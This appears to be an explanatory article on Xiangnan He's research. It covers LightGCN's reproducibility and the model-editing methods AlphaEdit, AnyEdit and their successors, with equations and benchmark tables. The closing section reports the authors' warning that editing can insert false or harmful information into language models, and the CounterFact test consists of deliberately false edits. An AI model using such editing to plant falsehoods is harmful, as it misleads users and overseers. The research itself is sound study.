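| RP³β | 0.1829 | 0.0671 | 0.0683 | 0.0170 | 0.0941 |
| EASE | 0.1661 | 0.0655 | 0.0710 | 0.0351 | 0.0925 |
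| GF-CF | 0.1849 | 0.0697 | 0.0710 | 0.0101 | 0.0819 |
| Most popular items | 0.0416 | 0.0125 | 0.0051 | 0.0472 | 0.0352 |

On Gowalla, LightGCN is competitive with the four older methods, but on Amazon-Book all four beat it easily, and RP³β's recall is 63% higher. RP³β's results suggest that Wang and colleagues were right that indirect paths are useful, but that a recommender can often use them without learning embeddings. Results on the new datasets are mixed. Three of the four older methods beat LightGCN on BookCrossing. On Allrecipes, where the average user has only eight interactions, LightGCN beats all four but does slightly worse than a plain list of popular recipes.

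Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2025), in *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, reran the original code and matched the published results on Gowalla and Amazon-Book, but scored about 5% lower on Yelp2018. As with NCF, much of the apparent progress came from weak baselines. In 2020, Xiangnan He and colleagues had reported a Yelp2018 recall of 0.0584 for the neural method Mult-VAE, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that it reached 0.0719 with better tuning, well above LightGCN. Matrix factorization with the BPR loss scored only 0.0382 on Yelp2018 even after tuning, but the older iALS version scored 0.0667.

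The data split was also a problem. LightGCN reused NGCF's supposedly random division into training and test sets. In a random split, items' popularity in the two sets should have a correlation close to 1. For Amazon-Book, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.50, while a new random split gave 0.95. All the models scored higher on the new split, but ItemKNN's NDCG was still about double LightGCN's, at 0.1680 to 0.0862, compared with 0.0624 to 0.0315 on the old split.

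### What beats it now

LightGCN is still a standard baseline in 2026, and *Rethinking Contrastive Learning for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2026) calls it a "widely adopted backbone" for newer graph methods. Many of these methods add contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same node and different embeddings to different nodes. He co-wrote an early example, SGL (2021). A later one, SimGCL, raised recall on Yelp2018 to 0.0724.

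*Why not Collaborative Filtering in Dual View?* (Guo, Lian and Zhou, 2026) did better still with a method called SaD, which trains matrix factorization and SLIM, uses the confident predictions of each as extra training data for the other, and adds their scores. Its recall was 0.1969 on Gowalla, 0.0731 on Yelp2018 and 0.0796 on Amazon-Book, where it nearly doubled LightGCN's published score. But SLIM, which dates from 2011, scored 0.0755 on Amazon-Book by itself, so the older method alone achieves most of that lead.

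Some methods simplify further than LightGCN by computing their answer directly. Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026), in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, compared LightGCN with several of these, including GF-CF and SVD-AE. On both Gowalla and Yelp2018, GF-CF was best for lists of 100 items and SVD-AE was best for lists of ten. Neither is a safe default for every dataset. On Allrecipes, GF-CF came last among the graph methods, with less than a quarter of LightGCN's recall.

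## Why did he turn to editing language models, and what does AlphaEdit do?

Xiangnan He's first papers on LLMs, in 2023, aimed to improve recommendations. In October 2024 he and seven co-authors released AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models. Neither AlphaEdit nor CoLLM, an earlier LLM paper of his, gives a personal reason for the change of subject. AlphaEdit can reliably change about 2,000 facts in the three main models from the original experiments. It fails on some newer models, and it often fails after longer series of edits. Later researchers also doubt that its central idea explains why it works.

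### From recommending to editing

TALLRec (2023), listed in USTC's *Publications*, was an early step in his lab's move to language models. It trains an LLM on recommendation data. Given the titles of items a user liked, the model predicts whether the user would like another item. It can draw on general knowledge about a new film that nobody has rated. But the text alone does not show that two books with similar descriptions may appeal to different readers.

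In *CoLLM*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by giving the LLM the embeddings of an ordinary recommender. Xiangnan He was a corresponding author. The prompt contains item titles and a placeholder each for the user and the item. A recommender such as matrix factorization or LightGCN supplies an embedding for each placeholder, and a small neural network converts it into the format of the LLM's token embeddings. The researchers first trained a small set of add-on weights for the LLM on text alone, then froze those weights and trained the converter, so that the model would still handle new items.

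They measured AUC, the chance that a liked item scores above a disliked one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Amazon books, matrix factorization scored 0.713, TALLRec 0.738 and the combination 0.811. An LLM with no recommendation training scored 0.482. The gain was much smaller with DIN, a stronger recommender that gives more weight to the past choices most relevant to the item being scored. DIN scored 0.816 alone and 0.825 inside CoLLM.

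From 2024 the lab's list also includes work on preference alignment, which trains LLMs to give the answers people prefer. He co-wrote β-DPO (2024) and, in 2025, AlphaDPO and three other papers on alignment. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an LLM on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The BPR loss that trained NGCF does much the same with pairs of items, and both losses have the form $-\log\sigma(\text{difference in scores})$. Alignment was therefore technically close to his work on recommenders, although this doesn't explain why he took it up.

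Editing language models was a project of the wider group. Junfeng Fang and Houcheng Jiang are AlphaEdit's equal first authors, and its corresponding authors are He and Xiang Wang, who was NGCF's first author. Fang had already worked with both of them on explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. Fang, Jiang and Wang released another editing method without He in the same month as AlphaEdit. Xiangnan He also kept working on recommenders, and the lab's 2025 list includes several of his papers on recommending with LLMs.

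### How locate-then-edit methods change a fact

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a common view of where an LLM stores its facts. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, whose last step multiplies a list of numbers $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give another list, $v = Wk$. On this view, $W$ works like a lookup table. The key $k$ encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympics were held in", and the value $v$ encodes the answer, "Paris".

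In locate-then-edit methods, researchers first look for the layers that matter most for a fact by adding noise to the model's internal states, restoring them bit by bit, and checking which restorations bring back the original answer. They then search for a value that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, they change $W$ so that the old key produces the new value.

Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ those of facts to preserve. MEMIT, the main earlier method, looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes the total error on both:

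$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

Nobody can list everything an LLM knows, so $K_0$ comes from a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. There are far more keys in the sample than numbers in each key, so in general no change can satisfy every equation exactly. Earlier methods gave more weight to the new facts, which did some damage to the old ones, and this damage adds up in sequential editing. After a series of MEMIT edits, including one that placed Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania, one model could only repeat the word "Romania".

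### The projection

AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that the preserved keys do not use. A projection matrix $P$ removes every other part of $\Delta$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0,$$

and the preserved facts keep their old values however large $\Delta$ is. The method can then drop the preservation term and minimize

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

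The middle term is regularization, which keeps the change small. The last term discourages the new edit from overwriting earlier ones, whose keys are stored in $K_p$.

For example, let $W = (1, 0)$, and let the one preserved key be $(1, 0)$, whose output is 1. The new key, $(1, 1)$, also has output 1, but its target is 3. The preserved key's second entry is zero, so $P$ allows changes only to the second entry of $W$. If that entry rises by $d$, the new key's output becomes $1 + d$. The method therefore minimizes $(d-2)^2 + d^2$, which gives $d = 1$ and $W = (1, 1)$. The preserved key's output is still 1. The new key's output rises from 1 to 2, halfway to the target, because regularization penalizes larger changes.

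If the new key is (1, 0.1) instead, only a small part of it lies in the free direction. The method now minimizes $(0.1d-2)^2 + d^2$, so $d$ is about 0.2 and the output rises by only 0.02, or 1% of the gap. An edit is therefore hard to make when its key closely resembles the preserved keys.

A set of 100,000 real keys usually leaves no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore look at the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$, which measure how strongly the preserved keys use each direction, and treat any below 0.01 as zero. This makes the guarantee approximate. Suppose the example has a second preserved key, (0, 0.05). Its direction has an eigenvalue of 0.0025, so $P$ treats the direction as free, and the edit that changes $W$ to $(1, 1)$ moves that key's output from 0 to 0.05. This change is small, but such changes can add up over thousands of edits.

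### The original results and the ICLR award

In the main experiment, Fang and colleagues changed 2,000 facts in each of three models, 100 at a time. The models were Meta's LLaMA3-8B and two older ones, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. CounterFact, one of their two test sets, consists of deliberately false edits. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and generalization is the same measure for reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still gives the correct answer the higher probability. Since each measure compares two answers, a model that has lost all its knowledge would score about 50%.

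| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT2-XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
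| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit's advantage in efficacy is large on LLaMA3-8B and small on GPT-J, where MEMIT already did well. AlphaEdit damages neighbouring facts less than MEMIT does, but it still damages them, and specificity on LLaMA3-8B fell by more than 20 points. Specificity also depends on the size of the Wikipedia sample. It fell to 56.1% when Fang and colleagues used only a tenth of the sample, though efficacy was still 95.2%.

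The abstract gives an average improvement of 36.7%, but the averages for editing alone are lower. Compared with the best earlier method in each case, AlphaEdit improved efficacy by 12.5% and generalization by 16.8%. Adding the projection to three existing methods improved their editing scores by 28.2%. An appendix covers two other models, and on one of them, phi-1.5, efficacy reached only 70.8%.

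LLaMA3-8B kept its general abilities after editing with AlphaEdit. On six language tests, it still scored at its original level after 3,000 edits, while models edited with the older methods scored close to zero after 2,000. But the edited models rarely gave correct answers to questions that depended on combining a new fact with others. On MQuAKE, a set of such questions, GPT-J scored 5.0% after AlphaEdit and 3.4% after MEMIT.

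AlphaEdit was one of three Outstanding Papers that ICLR (2025) chose from an initial pool of 36. Papers entered the pool through a senior reviewer's recommendation or exceptional review scores. The committee then ranked the finalists on theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour. The conference had accepted more than 3,600 papers, according to NUS Computing's *Prof Chua Tat Seng Receives Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025* (2025).

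### AnyEdit and longer texts

AlphaEdit suits short facts. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, February 2025) extended editing to longer material such as news, poems and computer code. Xiangnan He is a co-author, but Fang and Wang are the corresponding authors.

Most editing methods change the model's internal state at a single token and rely on that change to produce the whole answer. The change's influence fades as the answer gets longer, and AlphaEdit's results dropped sharply beyond about 30 tokens. AnyEdit splits the new text into chunks. With the prompt and earlier chunks as input, it adjusts the state at the last token of each chunk to make the next one likely. It then updates the weights to match the adjusted states.

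On a test of long answers with LLaMA3-8B, AnyEdit scored 93.0 for word overlap with the target text, compared with 26.6 for AlphaEdit and 23.7 for the unedited model. UnKE, an existing method for long texts, did about as well as AnyEdit (93.3), but AnyEdit did much better on reworded questions (95.6 to 78.4). Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.5% over strong baselines. Adding the chunking to other methods made editing about 25% slower. Jiang and colleagues had not adapted AnyEdit to long series of edits, which is the problem AlphaEdit addresses.

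### The 2026 reproduction

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the published code in June 2026 and confirmed the core scores on all three original models. LLaMA3-8B, for example, reached an efficacy of 99.3% and a specificity of 69.0%.

Suresh and Hariharan could not confirm the quality of the text that edited models write. Fluency, which penalizes repetition, was 8 to 15% lower than in the original paper. Consistency, which compares the model's text with a Wikipedia article about the new answer, was 3.4 on LLaMA3-8B instead of 32.4. The unedited model also scored far too low, so part of the problem was in the code that generates text. Replacing that code brought the unedited model closer to the published score, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the code or the editing caused the remaining problem.

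Results on newer models were uneven. Qwen2.5-3B did very well, with 99.8% efficacy and 80.0% specificity, but efficacy was only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of its feed-forward network, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this distorts the edit. They suggest that the method looks for facts in the wrong place in Phi-3 because its weight matrices are arranged differently. But the test itself may not have worked properly on Phi-3, which scored 46.4% before any edit, when a working model should strongly prefer the true answers.

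They also continued well past the original limit of 3,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models perform at about chance level. The later recoveries are odd because edits accumulate, so 5,000 more should not raise GPT-J's score from 48% to 98%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The figures for 5,000 edits are therefore uncertain, but other tests confirm that LLaMA3-8B deteriorates. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above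 0.8 to below 0.1.

LLaMA3-8B's score on XSTest, a test of refusal behaviour, also fell after about 5,000 edits. XSTest mixes dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, so a lower score can mean that the model refuses too little or too much. The drop therefore does not prove that the model became more willing to help with harm. It began at about the same point as the collapse on reading questions, and may be part of a general breakdown.

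### Why the protection fails, and later fixes

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit disturbs preserved knowledge by treating small eigenvalues as zero. The disturbance kept growing over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, and it was often larger than with MEMIT. They argue that the term for earlier edits, $K_p$, explains much of AlphaEdit's stability. New edits often overlap with old ones, and this term prevents the overlapping changes from piling up. They proved that the term makes the total change to the weights smaller if the edits do not conflict.

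Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, cast more doubt on the projection. In LLaMA3-8B, only a few dozen directions have eigenvalues above the threshold, so $P$ is almost the identity matrix and removes very little. When they switched the projection off, efficacy, generalization and specificity stayed nearly the same at most of the regularization strengths they tried, while changing the regularization strength made a large difference. A stricter threshold, which makes the projection remove more, improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy, so the trade-off that AlphaEdit was meant to eliminate came back.

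This is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least for LLaMA3-8B at the default settings. AlphaEdit's formula differs from MEMIT's in both its regularization and its projection, so a better score than MEMIT's cannot show which of the two helped. The findings of Liu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are consistent, since both the $K_p$ term and regularization limit how far the weights move. AlphaEdit still edits effectively, with efficacy between 99 and 100% on LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B in tests by Yang and colleagues.

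To fix these problems, BetaEdit restores the penalty for disturbing preserved facts and recalculates the projection about every 1,000 edits to protect earlier edits too. Liu and colleagues found that BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits on three models. FisherEdit instead drops the projection, estimates how much each weight matters to the model's predictions, and penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. Its average score on LLaMA3-8B was 88.8, only slightly above AlphaEdit's 87.7.

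Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit took almost exactly as long as MEMIT, about 223 seconds per 100 edits on LLaMA3-8B. But *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) points out that a direct implementation gets slower as past edits accumulate, and proposes an update that avoids the step that takes the most computation. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adapts AlphaEdit to merging edits from several users.

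### Statements on safety and misuse

AlphaEdit briefly suggests that null-space projection could improve particular abilities of an LLM, such as safety, mathematics or biochemistry, without harming its other abilities. It proposes this as future research and reports no experiment on safety. The later finding that the projection does little at its default setting makes the suggestion less promising, though a different use of projection might still work.

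They also warned that people could use editing to insert false or harmful information, and urged researchers to apply "strict validation and oversight". The CounterFact test illustrates the risk, since every successful edit in it replaces a true answer with a false one. In AnyEdit, He and his co-authors warned of unauthorized changes to a model's knowledge and called for careful deployment. Both papers present these as the joint views of all their authors, so He's own views are not clear from them.
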